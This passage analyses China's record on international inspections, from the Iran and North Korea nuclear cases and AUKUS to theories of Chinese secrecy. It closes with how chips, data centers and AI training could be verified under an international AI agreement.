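### The resolutions on Iran, 2006 to 2010

In February 2006 the IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. China voted in favour, although some of the undeclared material was uranium that China had sold to Iran in 1991. The Council then passed six resolutions on Iran in four years, and China voted for all of them. The resolution of December 2006 ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and to give the IAEA whatever access it requested to settle its questions. Such access went well beyond routine inspection of declared sites. Iran rejected the extra demands, though routine inspections continued.

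On Iran, China bargained mainly over the penalties. In 2006, China and Russia won a sanctions exemption for the Russian-built power reactor at Bushehr. In 2010, China resisted a new round of sanctions for months, and the final text did not restrict Iran's oil and gas trade.

China even accepted evidence from governments' intelligence, which it had tried to keep out of the nuclear test ban. An IAEA report of November 2011 on possible Iranian weapons research relied partly on intelligence from more than ten governments. Ten days later China voted for a Board resolution that expressed concern about the findings but set Iran no deadline.

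### Continuous monitoring under the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors gained access to the whole supply chain for enriched uranium, including workshops that ordinary safeguards do not cover.

| What inspectors could monitor | How | For how long |
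|---|---|---|
| The enrichment plant at Natanz | Daily visits on request | 15 years |
| Key centrifuge parts | Cameras and seals | 20 years |
| Uranium concentrate, the raw material for enrichment | Tracking of all that Iran produced or bought | 25 years |

The agreement also had a procedure for inspecting suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first explain its concern and could then request access. If Iran and the IAEA had not settled the matter within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by at least five votes. Iran then had three days to comply, so the whole process could take 24 days. Traces of uranium would probably survive that long, but Iran could remove computers or small test equipment.

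The voting rule is surprising given China's earlier positions. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the eight votes, just enough to send inspectors to an Iranian military base over the objections of China, Russia and Iran. In the test-ban talks, China had fought hard to keep a Western group from getting close to such a majority. But the test ban would have applied to China's own test site at Lop Nur, while the commission's authority was limited to Iran. The agreement also states that it sets no precedent for any other country.

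China gave up some of its power in the Security Council too. Under a mechanism called snapback, if any party reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so China alone could not have stopped the sanctions from returning.

### China's rejection of snapback in 2025

The United States left the agreement in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping within its limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and stopped the extra inspections in February 2021. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, citing Iran's "significant non-performance", according to *Iran* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

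China and Russia instead proposed extending the agreement for six months, in a draft resolution that also encouraged Iran to keep working with the IAEA. The draft failed on 26 September with four votes in favour and nine against (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned the next day.

China argues that the sanctions never legally came back, partly because the three European countries had stopped honouring the agreement themselves. They had sided with Washington after it withdrew and had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, according to Security Council Report (2025). China also objects that they skipped the agreement's 35-day procedure for settling disputes, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) set out.

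The argument about European conduct has some basis in precedent. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had already left the agreement. But the Europeans had not left, and they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. China had also agreed to a mechanism meant to work without its consent, and it refused to accept the result when the mechanism worked that way.

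The dispute soon extended to the IAEA's monitoring of Iran. In October 2025 China, Iran and Russia passed on a joint letter to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia, 2025, *Letter dated 30 October 2025 from the Permanent Representatives of China*, Iran and Russia). The joint letter said that the agency's mandate to report on monitoring under the 2015 agreement had lapsed and that the subject was no longer on the Board's agenda. It did not claim that Iran's ordinary safeguards duties had ended, since these come from the NPT.

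### Access to the bombed sites

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. More sites were attacked in a second war that began on 28 February 2026. Since suspending cooperation, Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr.

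Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Inspectors do not know where that uranium is, and by the IAEA's rule of thumb it is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

In Xinhua's *Political confrontation cannot solve Iranian nuclear issue* (2026), China's ambassador to the IAEA, Li Song, called the attacks the "fundamental reason" why safeguards cooperation had stopped. He pointed out that Israel attacked just after the Board had passed a resolution against Iran in June 2025. In June 2026 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such step in 20 years, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls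 for return to dialogue* (2026). Only China, Russia and Niger voted against either resolution.

Li's explanation is partly convincing. The attackers hit sites that inspectors had been visiting, and Iran may fear that new inspections would help attackers choose their next targets. Chinese strategists similarly worry about revealing where China keeps its warheads.

But Iran's statements suggest that safety is not the only obstacle. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible", but two weeks later its president said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western governments say Grossi has repeatedly found no technical reason for keeping inspectors out.

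The attacks also cannot explain China's earlier votes. In June 2020, five years before the first strikes, China voted against a Board resolution calling on Iran to let inspectors into two undeclared sites. It opposed another critical resolution in 2022. The change in its voting began after the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement.

Li says China wants safeguards cooperation to resume, but through diplomacy rather than under pressure from the Board. On 27 October, Grossi asked the Security Council for immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation". China used the meeting to criticise American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

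### The quarrel over samples in North Korea

North Korea left the NPT in 2003, and that August China began hosting talks in Beijing with both Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In a joint statement of September 2005, which China largely drafted, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons and return to IAEA safeguards. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb a year later, China voted for Security Council Resolution 1718, which required North Korea to give the IAEA access to any people, documents, equipment and sites it considered necessary. These terms were about as intrusive as inspection gets, but North Korea ignored them.

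The six-party talks led to inspections that were less ambitious but did take place. In 2007 IAEA inspectors returned to the nuclear complex at Yongbyon to confirm that its reactor had shut down. That September, Chinese experts toured the site with Americans and Russians to work out how to disable it.

In June 2008 North Korea gave a declaration of its nuclear activities to China, which chaired the six-party talks. The next month the six parties agreed to check it by visiting sites, reviewing documents and interviewing technical staff. Any other method would need unanimous agreement. The United States wanted much more, including access to undeclared military sites and the right to take samples. Scientists could have used samples from Yongbyon to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had made and compared the result with its declaration.

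American negotiators believed that North Korea had orally agreed in October to allow sampling. North Korea denied this in November. The six delegations met in Beijing in December, and China circulated a draft verification protocol. North Korea would not accept sampling in writing, and the talks have never resumed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009.

China's role in the dispute is hard to judge. It had an interest in any text that kept the talks going, and the unanimity rule gave North Korea a veto over the most important method. But China did not side with North Korea in rejecting written rules, and a stricter draft would presumably have failed too.

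### Ships, borders and sanctions panels

China voted for ten resolutions imposing or widening sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. It objected most consistently to searches of ships. After voting for Resolution 1718, its ambassador said that China did not approve of inspecting cargo going to and from North Korea. In 2017 the United States proposed letting navies use force to search certain ships on the high seas, but the final text required the consent of the country whose flag the ship flew. The *Yin He* search had given China a particular reason to care about ship searches.

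China was more flexible about its own border. A resolution of March 2016 required every country to inspect all North Korean cargo passing through its territory. In China, this meant that Chinese customs officers would inspect the cargo, with no foreigners present to check their work.

The Council had two panels of independent experts to investigate whether countries were breaking the sanctions, one for North Korea from 2009 and one for Iran from 2010. The panels had no right to enter a country without permission, and relied on shipping records, satellite images and information from governments. They were not very intrusive by the usual measures, but they could report on Chinese companies and ports, which inspectors at Natanz or Yongbyon could not.

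China delayed publication of the 2010 report by the panel on North Korea for about six months. It blocked the 2011 report, which described missile technology passing between North Korea and Iran through a third country. Diplomats said that country was China. Russia ended the panel in March 2024 by vetoing its renewal. China abstained after supporting Russia's call for a time limit on the sanctions.

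China itself cast a veto over Iran on 17 September 2026, when it and Russia blocked an extension of the UN Iran sanctions panel's mandate that 11 countries had voted for. Snapback had revived the panel in 2025, but the Security Council never approved the candidates the UN Secretary-General proposed for it. The panel was based on a 2010 resolution, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), and China had voted for that resolution.

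The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. The Chinese diplomat Sun Lei blamed the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Both explanations may be true. China bought most of Iran's exported oil before the war, so the experts would have had a lot of Chinese trade to examine.

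The table shows how far each arrangement reached and where China softened it.

| Arrangement | How intrusive it was | What China softened |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions on Iran, 2006–10 | Any access the IAEA requested, on paper | Penalties, especially on energy |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | Continuous monitoring, plus visits to undeclared sites within 24 days | The UN arms embargo, which it and Russia wanted to end early |
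| Six-party talks, 2007–09 | Monitoring of a shutdown at declared sites, without agreed sampling | Unclear; it tried to find wording that all six would accept |
| Resolutions on North Korea, 2006–17 | Any access the IAEA considered necessary, on paper | Searches of ships at sea |
| Sanctions panels | Investigation from outside | Publication of findings, and later the panels' existence |

China now says less about disarming North Korea. For years its officials named denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula as a goal. In the November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office calls for dialogue and an end to "aggressive deterrence and coercion", but the paragraph on the peninsula does not mention denuclearisation or inspectors.

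### Australia's nuclear-powered submarines

China resists pressure on Iran but demands stricter treatment of Australia. Under the AUKUS partnership of 2021, the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia, like Iran, belongs to the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons.

Inspectors cannot easily examine fuel inside a submarine on patrol. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a country use nuclear material for naval propulsion under a special arrangement with the IAEA. No country has yet used it. China objects that AUKUS, the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, would be the first transfer of naval reactors and weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. It wants all IAEA members to discuss the safeguards and decide by consensus, which would give China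 a veto.

The three AUKUS governments answer that the IAEA has the right to negotiate with Australia in confidence. The arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action" once it is ready, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). The governments also accuse China of using its regular agenda item on the subject to promote a political narrative.

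China has a reasonable technical point. Some Western specialists, including James Acton, have also warned that another country could use the same clause to move bomb material out of inspectors' sight. But a consensus rule would let China, or any other member, stop the arrangement without making the safeguards any stronger.

### Does China apply a double standard?

The NPT requires full safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran accepted that duty when it joined. This gives China an obvious defence if critics say it demands inspections abroad that it would never accept at home. The United States, Russia, Britain and France rely on the same exemption, so a charge of hypocrisy would apply to them too.

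The defence fits poorly with China's statements. China once denounced the NPT for discriminating between countries, and in its 2025 white paper it still promises to treat arms control "in a just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory manner". China also called the use of national intelligence unfair in the test-ban talks, yet accepted it against Iran. Chinese officials could reply that non-discrimination means treating countries alike when they have the same legal duties.

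The defence also covers only what the NPT requires. In 2015 Iran agreed to terms that went beyond the treaty, under sanctions that China had helped to impose. Those terms gave inspectors 25 years of access to Iran's uranium supply and let a group of rival governments vote on visits to its military bases. China has never accepted anything similar under pressure.

China's treatment of Iran and Australia is harder to defend, because the NPT gives both countries the same status. Inspectors have lost track of enough Iranian uranium for about ten bombs, yet China joined Russia and Iran in stating that the issue should "fundamentally remain a technical matter". Australia has not yet received any reactor fuel, but China wants governments to debate Australia's safeguards at every Board meeting. Western governments have also reversed their arguments, defending confidential technical talks for Australia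 while pressing for votes on Iran. They have the better case, because the Board has found Iran, but not Australia, in breach of its obligations.

China's own record on Iran shows the same inconsistency over time. Iran had the same basic duty to admit inspectors in 2026 as in 2006, when China voted to report Iran. But by 2026 China's relationship with the governments asking for the vote had changed, the United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal, and Iran had been bombed.

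### Chinese expertise, and trust in inspectorates

China now has people who understand inspections, so if it rejects a form of verification today, ignorance of how it works is unlikely to be the reason. Its foreign ministry set up a department for arms control in 1997, according to Gill and Medeiros, and around the same time China agreed to report its trade in nuclear materials to the IAEA voluntarily. Under the 2015 agreement, Chinese engineers helped redesign Iran's reactor at Arak so that it would produce much less plutonium. Chinese specialists have also served on the UN sanctions panels.

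China accepts technical work by international inspectorates more readily than the use of their findings against a country. It has supported the IAEA's technical work in Iran and rarely disputes the agency's measurements, but it objects when the IAEA's Board uses them to condemn a country or refer it to the Security Council. It also objected when the OPCW assigned blame for attacks in Syria. Yet China has also asked the IAEA to take a political position. In October 2026 it urged the agency to oppose "unilateralism and protectionism", according to China Daily's *China calls on IAEA to back peaceful nuclear cooperation, diplomacy on Iran* (2026).

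Chinese suspicion of inspectors also has a basis in what happened in Iraq. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection commission there as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. China abstained that December when the Security Council created a new commission. In 2002, despite the evidence that inspectors could double as spies, China voted to give the new commission unrestricted access to Iraq.

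## Four explanations of the record, tested against the cases

China voted to let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq and has admitted hundreds of inspectors to its own chemical plants, but it won't say how many warheads it has. Scholars and officials usually attribute this record to China's military weakness, its fear of foreign spies, its concern for its reputation, or rivalry between its ministries. All four explanations could be partly true, but each rules out some behaviour that the others allow, so the cases can show where each one fails.

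### What each explanation rules out

The weakness explanation is that China resists whatever would expose or restrain an inferior force. In *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) traces this resistance to American nuclear threats in the 1950s, a Soviet one in 1969, and the partial test ban of 1963, which the existing nuclear powers hoped would keep China from building a bomb. Chinese leaders came to see arms control as a tool for holding their country back. If weakness explains everything, China should refuse limits that would seriously constrain it while it is weak, accept measures that reveal nothing about its forces, and become more transparent as those forces become harder to destroy.

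According to the sovereignty explanation, China resists foreign inspectors on its territory regardless of the balance of power, because it expects some of them to be spies. Americans often describe this as a cultural preference for secrecy. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, rejects that description but finds that China has a narrower fear that powerful countries would misuse inspections for espionage. If the broad version were right, China would keep inspectors out of civilian plants as well as military bases, even after its forces had caught up.

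The reputation explanation is that China accepts burdensome terms when refusing would leave it isolated, especially in front of developing countries. It grew out of a question the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked in 1996: had Chinese officials learned to believe in cooperative security, or had they only adapted, pursuing their old goals by new means? His later book *Social States* studies how mimicry, social influence and persuasion can lead a state to cooperate against its material interests. If reputation decides the matter, China should accept burdensome terms only when it is alone in refusing them, and should then accept them before long.

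The bureaucratic explanation is that the outcome depends on which body leads on the issue. Most of the evidence for it comes from Gill and Medeiros, who also give weight to foreign pressure. The Foreign Ministry has to deal with the governments that China offends, while the military and the weapons laboratories would have to work under the limits. If this explanation is right, China should answer similar demands differently when different bodies are in charge, and an issue that the military leads should stay closed to inspection even under strong foreign pressure.

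### The cases side by side

The ratings in the table are rough judgements. The table includes one agreement that arms control histories tend to leave out. In April 1997 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit their forces within 100 km of China's borders with the other four, and to inspect one another.

| Case | Military secrecy at stake | Reciprocity | Isolation if China refuses | International inspectorate | Outcome |
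|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits to chemical plants | Low | Same duties for all members | High | Yes | Accepted |
| Chemical challenge inspections | Possibly high | Same duties for all members | High | Yes | Accepted in law, never requested |
| Safeguards at civilian nuclear sites | Low | Much like other nuclear powers | Low | Yes | Accepted at sites China lists |
| Test-ban inspections, 1996 | High | Same duties for all members | Very high | Yes | Signed after bargaining, not ratified |
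| Forces near the northern and western borders, 1997 | Moderate | Mutual | Low | No | Accepted |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Moderate | Same duties for all members | Moderate, until Washington refused | Planned | Opposed visits to suspected sites |
| Laboratory audits in Wuhan, 2021 | Unclear | None | Moderate | Yes, with no right of entry | Refused |
| Limits on warheads | Very high | Equal rules, unequal forces | Low | None proposed | Refused |
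| Launch notices and similar steps, 2023–24 | Low | Mutual | Low | Not needed | Talks suspended |
| Inspections in Iran | None of China's own | None | High | Yes | Supported at first, often opposed since 2020 |

Ten cases are too few for statistics, and the columns tend to be correlated. For example, international inspectorates mostly visit places where China has little to hide. It is more useful to compare pairs of cases that differ in only one or two respects.

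### How far weakness explains the record

China's refusal to discuss warhead numbers fits the weakness explanation best. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) similarly interprets China's latest white paper as showing that the government is more interested in equalising its nuclear relationship with the United States than in arms control.

The test ban fits badly with the explanation that China always puts its own capabilities first, because a government that did so would not have signed. China had a tiny long-range force and wanted lighter warheads for new mobile missiles. According to Gallagher, experts from its weapons laboratory and its military said that a ban would at least slow the development of new designs. Wu agrees that the treaty fixed China's programme at a low technical level.

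China may have given up less by signing the nuclear test ban than it seemed to. In 1999 its government announced that it had mastered the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturisation in the 1970s and 1980s. If this was true, China had less need for further tests than foreigners assumed. But the government was responding to an American accusation that it had stolen warhead designs, so it had a motive to overstate what it had achieved alone.

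Growth in its nuclear stockpile should also have made China more open by now. By the estimates Wu cites, the stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, but China still doesn't disclose a total. Wu thinks this is because beliefs formed when China was weak have outlasted the weakness, and because Chinese strategists worry about future American interceptors and strike weapons as well as current ones. He wants Washington to show restraint and accept that each country can destroy the other, to give Chinese strategists a reason to reconsider.

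That may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to test. If China stays closed as its arsenal grows, Wu can point to old habits or to weapons that the United States has not yet built. An American offer to limit missile defences would be a clearer test. If China still refused to discuss the size of its arsenal, weakness would no longer be a good explanation.

### Foreigners, and who sends them

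The chemical inspections alone refute the broad sovereignty explanation. A government that objected to foreign inspectors as such would not have admitted them more than 700 times or let Russian officers check its border forces.

The cases better fit a narrower version of this explanation, in which China resists inspections when a rival can choose the place or time. That would explain why China fought over who could start an inspection under the test ban and the biological protocol, but let American weapons scientists visit Lop Nur as guests. The border agreement fits less well, though China's good relations with Russia may explain the exception.

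Chemical challenge inspections and test-ban inspections are useful to compare because the duties were equal in both cases and China would have been conspicuous outside either treaty. China accepted a rule for chemical inspections that it was opposing for test-ban inspections two years later. A lasting attitude to sovereignty can't explain that change, but the *Yin He* search or the greater secrets at Lop Nur could.

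Chinese officers did not treat fear of spying and military weakness as separate reasons for secrecy. In the 1990s, Gallagher writes, American officers gave Chinese officers detailed briefings and offered visits to sensitive sites, hoping for the same in return. The Chinese military suspected that the Americans wanted to gather intelligence and show off their strength. It also thought that a much weaker country could not safely reveal as much. China did open some installations that no American had seen, but the Americans considered this minimal. Some concluded that the Chinese reasons were partly true and partly a cover for not wanting outsiders to look at the military at all.

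Gallagher also finds that Chinese specialists regard verification as an integral part of a treaty, but that China may accept measures under a binding agreement that it would refuse as a separate gesture of openness. That fits the difference between the civilian cases, since China had promised access to the chemical plants but not to the Wuhan laboratories.

### How much isolation can achieve

In his original article, which used evidence up to the autumn of 1995, Johnston predicted that China would cooperate in the test-ban talks enough to improve its image, but would not commit itself in 1996 if that meant giving up tests it needed. China then gave up the tests and signed the treaty.

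This contradicts the view that China only pretends to cooperate, but it doesn't show that Chinese officials had learned to believe in cooperative security. Gill and Medeiros found that the winning side in Beijing had argued from the national interest, and that one of its main arguments was China's image as a responsible great power. Reputation explains the signature better than Johnston's original alternatives do.

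But isolation worked slowly. In late 1995 China voted against a UN resolution urging an end to nuclear tests. It conducted six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, more than twice its average pace, and some came in months when it had never tested before. Condemnation seems to have led the weapons scientists to hurry at first, and only later to have led the government to stop testing.

Governments under pressure also tend to do the least that will satisfy their critics. In August 1995 a forum of Asian and Pacific governments encouraged its members to publish annual statements of defence policy. Three months later China issued its first white paper on arms control, but most of the information in it was already public. Its 1998 defence white paper, timed for the forum's next meeting, contained little more. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* describes something similar in Cold War talks on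 conventional weapons, where governments that disagreed about an institution but felt social pressure to create one agreed to a weak, face-saving compromise. China's signature without ratification has had much the same effect, though other countries have done the same.

The effect of pressure also depends on who applies it. Developing countries cared about nuclear tests, but few have pressed China to publish its warhead numbers. American pressure alone does not isolate China. Wu thinks attempts to shame China, like the empty seats with Chinese flags in Vienna, only confirm its belief that arms control is a political weapon. China's recent votes on Iran suggest that it has become less afraid of standing nearly alone, but that evidence is limited because Russia voted the same way and the resolutions would not have sent anyone to China.

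Gallagher, by contrast, argues that China and the United States start from different ideas about security, and that China signed the test ban because the superpowers seemed to be moving toward its own. They had declared that a nuclear war could not be won, cut their arsenals and withdrawn many short-range weapons. But these steps made China safer and left it more exposed to criticism, so they fit the weakness and reputation explanations too. Later events have also weakened her case. In 2019 she wrote that Chinese ideas helped to explain why there had not yet been a major nuclear build-up, but China's build-up became obvious within two years.

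### Disputes inside the Chinese government

The test ban is the best-documented dispute. People in the military and the nuclear weapons complex said that China was "not technically ready" to sign a treaty, though they did not oppose one in principle. They pointed out that the United States had far more test data, had more money to keep its warheads reliable without testing, and might soon deploy missile defences. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's standing was at stake, and that a treaty would encourage Washington and Moscow to disarm further and give China a peaceful setting for economic growth. Sha Zukang, China's negotiator in Geneva, was especially active in making this case to military leaders. The top leadership sided with the ministry.

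The losing side still gained a good deal. Gill and Medeiros think some of China's early bargaining positions, including those on inspections, slowed the talks and gave the scientists time for more tests. China dropped its main objections shortly after announcing that it had only one test left. When the government declared its moratorium in July 1996, it made a point of praising the scientists and soldiers who had built the bomb.

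Opinion did not divide neatly between the military and the foreign ministry. Zou Yunhua, a military officer on the Geneva delegation, wrote in 1994 that a test ban was inevitable, while Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand to ban every nuclear explosion unreasonable. China's leaders made the final decision, and the ministry may have won because they already cared about the country's image. If so, the bureaucratic explanation mostly describes how concern for reputation influenced the decision.

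The ministry had less influence over the military's own business. China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988. Accounts differ over whether the ministry opposed the deal or only worried about its consequences, but it did not stop the sale. The ministry also had little part in promoting military transparency. Officers led the small team that wrote the 1998 defence white paper, and the paper revealed little, which fits the bureaucratic explanation. But the paper's subject was also more secret than a chemical plant. The body in charge usually changes along with the secrets at stake, so it is hard to tell which matters.

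Nearly all this evidence comes from the 1990s, when Chinese officials discussed such arguments with foreign researchers. Much less is known about the arguments under Xi Jinping. In January 2016 he broke up the military's general departments and put their work under the Central Military Commission. One of them, the armaments department, had housed the military's arms control staff. Xi chairs the commission, and the Foreign Ministry has no seat on it. Jiang Zemin also chaired it in 1996, so the formal hierarchy is not new, but Xi decides more himself than Jiang did and removes senior officers more readily.

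The Foreign Ministry's arms control department still speaks for China abroad, and its director led the Chinese side in the November 2023 talks, but that does not mean it can promise access to anything the military controls. Gill and Medeiros expected contact with foreigners to spread expertise, and younger leaders to bring slightly more openness. Wu says semi-official dialogues gave missile force officers some experience of nuclear diplomacy. But the Pentagon stopped supporting those dialogues in 2019, and many Chinese specialists are now reluctant to travel to the United States. If Xi settles the important questions himself, knowing which ministry leads a negotiation helps less in predicting the result than it did in 1996.

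### Relations with Washington

None of the four explanations accounts well for the end of the 2023–24 talks. The Foreign Ministry was in charge and little secrecy was at stake, but China broke off the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its votes on Iran also changed as its relations with Washington worsened.

Gill and Medeiros had already concluded that the wish for good relations with the United States was a key influence on Chinese policy. In 1997, as part of a summit with President Clinton, China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. It gave up selling Iran two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. In return, the United States was to activate a nuclear trade agreement the two countries had signed in 1985. Chinese officials said their leaders' main motive was better relations with Washington, since China's nuclear industry could buy what it needed from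 France, Russia or Canada.

That bargain was about exports, and good relations might not secure access to Chinese territory. The state of relations seems to affect China's voluntary contacts and votes much more than its compliance with treaty duties. For example, China has kept admitting chemical weapons inspectors in years when it would hardly talk to the Pentagon.

### What the Soviet Union and the United States did

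Soviet leaders feared inspectors as spies long before Chinese leaders did. In 1955 Nikita Khrushchev rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other photograph it from the air, calling it espionage. In the test-ban talks that ended in 1963, Moscow offered at most three inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven. They settled for a treaty that didn't cover underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union also had a weakness to hide at first, because around 1960 it had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared.

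By the early 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal roughly matched the American one, but Moscow refused inspections of its military sites for more than another decade. It changed course under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and win Western trust. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of military activities on its territory with no right of refusal. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed in December 1987. Parity may have made this change easier, but it did not cause it. A larger Chinese arsenal might likewise make inspections less dangerous for China without making its leaders want them.

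The United States showed that a strong country can be just as wary of inspection. In 1984 it proposed chemical inspections "anytime, anywhere", when it could expect Moscow to refuse. Moscow accepted in August 1987. Washington then had to consider foreign inspectors at its own sites, and in 1991 it proposed letting the host restrict their access. Its main rival was falling apart by then, so weakness doesn't explain the proposal. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. A year later, Gallagher notes, it listed the nuclear operations, laboratories and other facilities that Chinese officers could not be shown.

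Much of China's conduct is therefore ordinary for a great power. It guards its most valuable secrets, suspects inspectors of spying, and is more willing to have other countries inspected than itself. It also has a habit of breaking off talks over unrelated disputes. Russia did something similar in 2023, when it suspended New START while complaining about Western help for Ukraine.

China is unusual in never having given an adversary's inspectors the right to enter its military sites. For years, American and Soviet inspectors made short visits to each other's missile bases, and each side kept a resident team at one of the other's missile plants. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the border agreement, which China made with neighbours it was on good terms with and which did not cover its nuclear weapons. But China has never had a nuclear rival of equal strength, or an offer of mutual inspection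 designed for a smaller force, so its record could reflect its circumstances as much as its attitudes.

The Soviet case is also a reason not to infer too much from inspections of China's chemical plants. In the late 1980s, Gorbachev's government let American inspectors count missiles at the bases it had agreed to open, while it secretly continued to run the largest biological weapons programme in history, in violation of a treaty the Soviet Union had helped to write.

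## What monitoring of chips, data centers and training would require China to open

An AI restraint agreement would limit or slow some kind of AI development. As with the Soviet biological weapons programme, a violation might take place at sites that inspectors had no right to enter. Other governments would have to check both what China's declared data centers were doing and whether it had undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into the same two parts.

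Inspectors would need to find out how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they compute. Most proposals focus on chips because they are made in factories and need electricity, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds.

The access that inspectors need depends on how strict the agreement is. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) would only require AI companies to report how they divide their compute between research and other uses, and outside auditors to check the reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a far stricter draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would limit training, the computation that sets a model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how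 the model behaves. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

### Finding the chips

Satellites can look for data centers without China's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that they reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The main clue is cooling equipment that is too large for an ordinary building of that size. Smaller sites look much like hospitals or offices from above. Electricity records could help, because a data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night. But Chinese utilities would have to provide the records, which would also show how much power factories and possibly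 military sites use.

Even with all these methods, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their figure for satellites rests on one open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

Inspectors could also compare the chips that factories have made with the chips that governments have declared. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and address from the factory onwards. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories too. There they could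 learn which machines a factory has and how many working chips it produces, information that American export officials would like to have.

A registry would also expose smuggling. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). An honest Chinese declaration would reveal any smuggled chips to the American government, whose law the smugglers broke. Without an amnesty, the chips' owners would have a strong reason to leave them out.

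Location checks let a verifier test a registry from a distance. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 200 km away. Nobody enters the building, and the check only has to reveal the chip's identity and rough location. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and estimate that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't find chips that are still in a warehouse.

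Researchers have built a basic location-tracking tool for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the American chip industry's association has called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia staff told him the company could meet them. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. These tools exist to enforce American export controls, and Beijing already distrusts them, so a treaty would probably need verification servers that neither country controlled alone.

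### Watching a declared data center

The simplest way to check a declared site is to visit it. Inspectors would receive an inventory and a floor plan, pick serial numbers at random and confirm that the machines were real and working. They would see the make of the chips, the cooling and the wiring, but would not need access to any software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels.

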